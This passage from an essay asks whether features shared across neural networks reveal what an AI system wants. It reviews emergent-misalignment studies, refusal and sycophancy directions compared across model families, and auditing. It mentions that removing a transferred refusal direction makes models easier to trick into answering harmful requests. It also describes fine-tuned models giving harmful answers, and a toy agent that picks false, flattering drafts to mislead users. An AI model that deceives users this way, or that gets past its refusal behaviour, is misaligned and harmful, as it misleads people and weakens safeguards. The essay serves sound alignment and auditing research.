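Agreement between networks does little to help us choose between these verdicts. A network's features could be real without being shared, so someone who believes in one real decomposition needn't expect any agreement. Even a great deal of agreement is compatible with there being no real decomposition, since an interpreter may find the same decomposition useful for several networks. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the first verdict more testable by adding that networks with different designs and objectives should share their abstractions.

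Varying the method on a single network is more informative. So far, the share of SAE entries that are stable has depended on the type of SAE, and which entries appear has depended on the size of the dictionary. We would expect this if several decompositions were real or none were, but someone who believes in one real decomposition can still attribute the variation to flawed tools. That explanation will become less convincing if the tools improve and the lists still differ. If instead sparsity, causal role and brevity of description all picked out the same list in a large model, and a method that assumed none of them also found it, the best explanation would be that the list was there before anyone looked, which would count against the interpreter's side.

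## Going from shared features to what a system wants

Two agents can have exactly the same features and want opposite things. This counts against Goals, the last premise of the argument from agreement. Under that premise, if sparsity, causal role and brevity of description all picked out the same list of features in a large model, and separately trained models shared the list, then the list would determine what the model wants.

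### Same features, opposite goals

Imagine two AI agents that each choose one of three draft answers to send to a user. Both represent a draft x by the same two features, so f(x) = (accurate, flattering). Both score a draft by multiplying the features by the weights w = (1, −0.5) and adding up the results, which we write as w·f(x):

| Draft | f(x) | w·f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and blunt | (1, 0) | 1 |
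| Accurate and flattering | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| False and flattering | (0, 1) | −0.5 |

One agent sends the draft with the highest score, which is accurate and blunt, and the other sends the draft with the lowest score, which is false and flattering. Judging by their choices, the first wants to inform the user and the second wants to mislead them.

Because f is the same in both agents, every similarity measure would be at its maximum. Their kernels are identical, and each draft has the same neighbours in both. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained in the same way on both would learn the same dictionary. The agents also give each draft the same score, and differ only in whether the last step picks the draft with the largest score or the smallest.

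Ordinary language models have the same freedom in their last layer. Roeder and colleagues proved that two models with equal probabilities must have the same final representation up to an invertible linear map, but the reverse doesn't hold. If we keep f(x) and negate every output vector g(y), the most likely output becomes the least likely.

A network's goal sometimes affects which features it learns, but training could still produce such a pair, because opposite goals often require the same knowledge. A pharmacist and a poisoner both need to know which doses are lethal, so we should expect them to draw many of the same distinctions.

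A better objection is that the example leaves out the rest of the network, and that anyone who saw the last step could tell the agents apart. That is right, so an agent's goals may still be a fact about its internals. But we would learn that fact by studying how this particular agent uses its features, and finding the same features in other agents wouldn't help.

### Aims as features

The defender can reply that goals may be features too. A network might have a direction that is active when it pursues a certain goal, and if the same direction appeared in many networks, convergence would be direct evidence about goals.

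Chalmers allows that some features could correspond to goals, but he shows that they would be hard to recognise. Researchers at Anthropic found an SAE entry in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The entry might stand for the concept, for a trait of the model, or for the goal of being sycophantic.

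To separate these possibilities, we can use a principle that Chalmers describes, on which a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. An aim therefore works together with beliefs, and the action should change when the beliefs do. Suppose we find a direction that seems to concern the user's approval. We would expect different results depending on what it is:

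| Test | Concept of approval | Habit of flattering | Aim of winning approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads a story about someone who craves approval | Active | Probably inactive | Probably inactive |
| We strengthen the direction while the model answers a question | It writes about approval | It flatters more | It does whatever it believes will please |
| We say that this user hates flattery | Little change | It still flatters | It becomes blunt |

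Convergence would support the Goals premise only if separately trained networks each had a direction that counts as an aim under these tests, and the aim had the same object in every network. Most existing evidence comes from strengthening or removing a direction, and the results of that test are often ambiguous.

### Misalignment directions in models with a common parent

Fine-tuning takes an already trained model, called the base model, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are narrow and harmful, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, the model may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

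In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted a fine-tuned model's average activity during aligned answers from its average activity during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity can cause misalignment, and removing it can reduce misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, compared with about 0 expected by chance. This comparison is valid only if the models' axes correspond, which they do here because the models were fine-tuned from the same base.

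Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether the agreement holds for more varied training data. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and compared the directions from different datasets within each model. One dataset consisted of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code with the same content.

| Base model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
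|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions agree when the datasets have a similar format, but they agree much less when one dataset is advice and the other is code. So the direction seems to depend partly on the format of the training data, even when the content is the same.

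Removing misalignment directions gave a more worrying result. The Olmo model that Li, Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

Much of what fine-tuned models share probably comes from their base model. Li, Dai and colleagues used the base model's activity to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity from before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

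Fine-tuned models may share components as well as directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They looked for the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text) that pushed each model's activity furthest toward its misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Three sets of five heads picked at random from the model's 368 would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

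Replacing each model's top five heads with those of the base model reduced misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another, the donor heads restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the three models misbehave partly through the same components, though Haseeb and Tahir tested these interventions on only nine prompts. All three models also began with the same heads, so the result doesn't show that models trained from scratch would agree.

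Other researchers interpret emergent misalignment as a change of character. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) compute "persona vectors" from the difference between a model's activity under instructions to be evil and its activity under instructions to be kind. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* reports that these vectors transfer across datasets that cause misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues doubt that the fine-tuned models have simply become evil characters. When they instructed base models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent relation to distance from the fine-tuning data. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same questions.

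"Misalignment" may not correspond to a single goal. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight openly available models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Even if all of them shared a direction, we could not infer from it what any one of them was trying to do.

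### Directions shared across model families

Comparing models from different developers removes the common parent, but the models' axes no longer correspond. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, solved this with 300 fixed prompts, called anchors. They describe any direction in a model by its cosine with the model's activity on each anchor, relative to the average, which gives a list of 300 numbers that they can compare across models.

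Kim and Han applied this to ten "behavioral axes", including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. Each axis was the difference between a model's average activity on 100 positive prompts and on 100 negative ones. Among the first four families, the average cosine similarity between versions of the same axis in different models was 0.79. It was 0.19 between Gemma and the others. The 0.79 is probably somewhat inflated, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that maximised this agreement.

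They also built a refusal direction for Mistral from the other models, without any labelled examples from Mistral. On one set of prompts, Mistral's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher when they pushed its activity forward along this direction than when they pushed it backward. On two other sets, the differences were 43 and 46 points.

The refusal axis could represent the concept "this request is harmful" just as well as a shared aim, since it is the difference between a model's activations on harmful and benign requests, recorded before the model answers. Strengthening that concept would make a model trained to turn down harmful requests refuse more, but it might make a model that wanted to cause harm more eager to help. The steering result therefore fits both interpretations, and the two models would resemble our agents with the same scores and opposite choices.

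*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests more strictly whether the direction is shared. A flexible map fitted between two models can manufacture the target model's own refusal direction, so the paper allows only a rotation, which cannot. Removing the transported direction made non-transformer models easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and removing a random direction transported the same way had much less effect. This is strong evidence for a shared direction, but the direction is again the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it may still be a concept.

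Another problem is that the best direction for detecting something may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose true statements raise the activity of two neurons by 1 each on average, but the neurons also vary for other reasons, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The best weights for detecting true statements are then 1 and 1/4, because the second neuron is noisier. But true statements differ from false ones by (1, 1) on average, so that is the natural direction in which to push the model if we want it to treat a statement as true.

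Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, which is (1, 1) in our example, Σ is the table of variances and covariances within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is 0, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.25. When λ is 8, the ratio is 1 to 0.75, and it approaches 1 to 1 as λ grows. Each direction served both as a probe, which detects whether a concept is present, and as a steering vector, which is added to the model's activity.

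In tests on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the best probe for truthfulness or sentiment was never the best direction for steering. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between the averages, when both disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

They then transferred the directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. The transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own, and they kept less than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. By thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the test material less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss. Still, the directions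 for reading a concept seem to be more similar across models than the directions for changing it. Goals depend on how a system uses its concepts, so the opposite result would have supported the argument from agreement better.

### Attitudes to propositions

A goal needs an object, so an active direction alone is not a goal. Chalmers calls for propositional interpretability, which would explain an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the door is locked or wanting it to be locked. His long-term aim is thought logging, which would record a system's important beliefs, goals and probabilities as they occur. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

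Current methods can supply only parts of such a log. SAEs can find many features without researchers specifying them in advance, but most of these features correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. To get from "Australia" and "hot" to "Australia is hot", we also need to know which concepts the network has combined. Chalmers cites Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained some probes to detect names and countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activity.

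Goals are harder to recover than beliefs. Researchers could train a probe to read a model's picture of an Othello board because they knew where the pieces were, but nobody has a list of a system's true goals to train a probe on. Chalmers distinguishes two sources of a state's content: the information the state carries about the world and the use the system makes of the state. A belief that the door is locked should usually occur when the door is locked, but a desire for a locked door often occurs when it is unlocked. So the content of a goal must depend mainly on use, and Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate in many ways.

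*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that propositional interpretability faces the problem raised by Quine and Davidson. If interpretationism is right and several incompatible sets of attitudes fit a system equally well, a thought log has no unique sequence of beliefs and goals to record. Its contents would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

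Chalmers could reject interpretationism, since his project doesn't depend on it. He discusses several theories of what gives a state its content, including causal theories and theories based on a system's evolutionary or learning history, but says that no theory is close to complete. Until one is, anyone who infers a goal from a network's features has to choose which theory to apply.

### One number, two interpretations

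Here is a case in which the features and the behaviour are both fixed. An agent that manages a company's files always asks for permission before deleting an old one. Suppose we have its privileged list of features, and one of them has a strength of 9 whenever it asks. The agent asks if this number is greater than the cost of interrupting someone, which is 5. The 9 could be the product of a belief and a desire in more than one way:

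| Interpretation | Chance that someone needs the file | How bad the agent takes the loss to be | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cares a lot about losing files | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| The agent cares little about losing files | 90% | 10 | 9 |

Both interpretations fit the list of features and every request the agent has made. If the network computes only the product of the chance and the badness, none of its features represents either one separately. Finding the same feature in a hundred other networks would not show which interpretation is right, because it would be ambiguous in the same way in each of them.

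We can try to separate the interpretations by changing the agent's belief. Suppose we tell it that someone definitely needs the file, and raise the loss from interrupting to 20. If the agent cares a lot, the expected loss from deleting the file is now 90, so it should ask. If it cares little, the expected loss is 10, so it should delete the file. But if it does delete the file, someone could still claim that it cares a lot and didn't believe us, and that it put the chance of someone needing the file below 22% (20/90).

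To rule this out, we would need to know what the agent believed without relying on what it did. This may be possible if the network also has a separate representation of whether someone needs a file. We can find out which files people need, so we could train a probe for that belief and check the probe. Resolving the ambiguity would still require evidence about how this agent's beliefs and actions are related.

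A system may also have no goals. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of the leading philosophical theories. They hold that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act, and that the evidence on these is inconclusive. Language models' behavior in games suggests that they make plans, but it is unclear whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

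### What an auditor can conclude

Convergence can still help an auditor, who has to judge whether a system is safe to use, narrow down the system's possible goals. An agent can hardly aim at flattering answers if it doesn't distinguish them from other answers, so a well-tested list of concepts that recur across models suggests which goals a new model could have. The list can't rule out a goal with certainty, because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss some features.

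Convergence can also provide a common vocabulary, so that results about one model's "harmful request" direction can guide the study of another's. But agreement between the networks is evidence for the direction, not for the label we give it. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to explain why people in a community are dying younger, and identifies a crucial factor that doesn't fit any human category. Several networks could share a category for such a factor, and the nearest English word would mislead us about all of them.

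The most practical use is to check probes across models. A probe that works only on the model it came from may have picked up a quirk of that model. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes did well on models from other families, and Kim and Han's probes, trained on some families, worked on others without labelled examples from them. On average, they ranked a positive example above a negative one 95% of the time in the four families that agreed, and 74% of the time in Gemma. But most of these tests used the benchmarks the probes came from, so a probe that had learned a quirk of its benchmark could pass on every model. For refusal, Kim and Han also tested the probe on two other benchmarks without retraining it. In the same four families, it ranked harmful requests above benign ones 96% of the time on one and 81% on the other. An auditor should likewise test a probe on material from outside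 its original benchmark.

Suppose an auditor knows a direction that is active during misaligned answers in several models, and finds a matching one in a new model. If the new model was fine-tuned from the same base as the others, the match may be due only to that shared base. If it comes from an unrelated developer, the auditor has good reason to think that the model distinguishes the two kinds of answer. The match doesn't show that the model aims to misbehave in either case, because a model that avoids harmful answers also needs to make that distinction.

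The auditor also can't assume that removing the direction will make the model safer. In the Olmo experiment, removing a direction taken from another fine-tuned model more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers, even though the two models shared a base model. The auditor has to test the removal on the model being audited.

The same caution applies to reassuring results. Suppose the new model's features match those of a model people have safely used for years. The auditor can conclude that the two models draw similar distinctions and that probes for the trusted model's beliefs are worth trying on the new one. But the match gives no reason to think the new model wants the same things. The agent that sends the false, flattering draft would pass this comparison perfectly.
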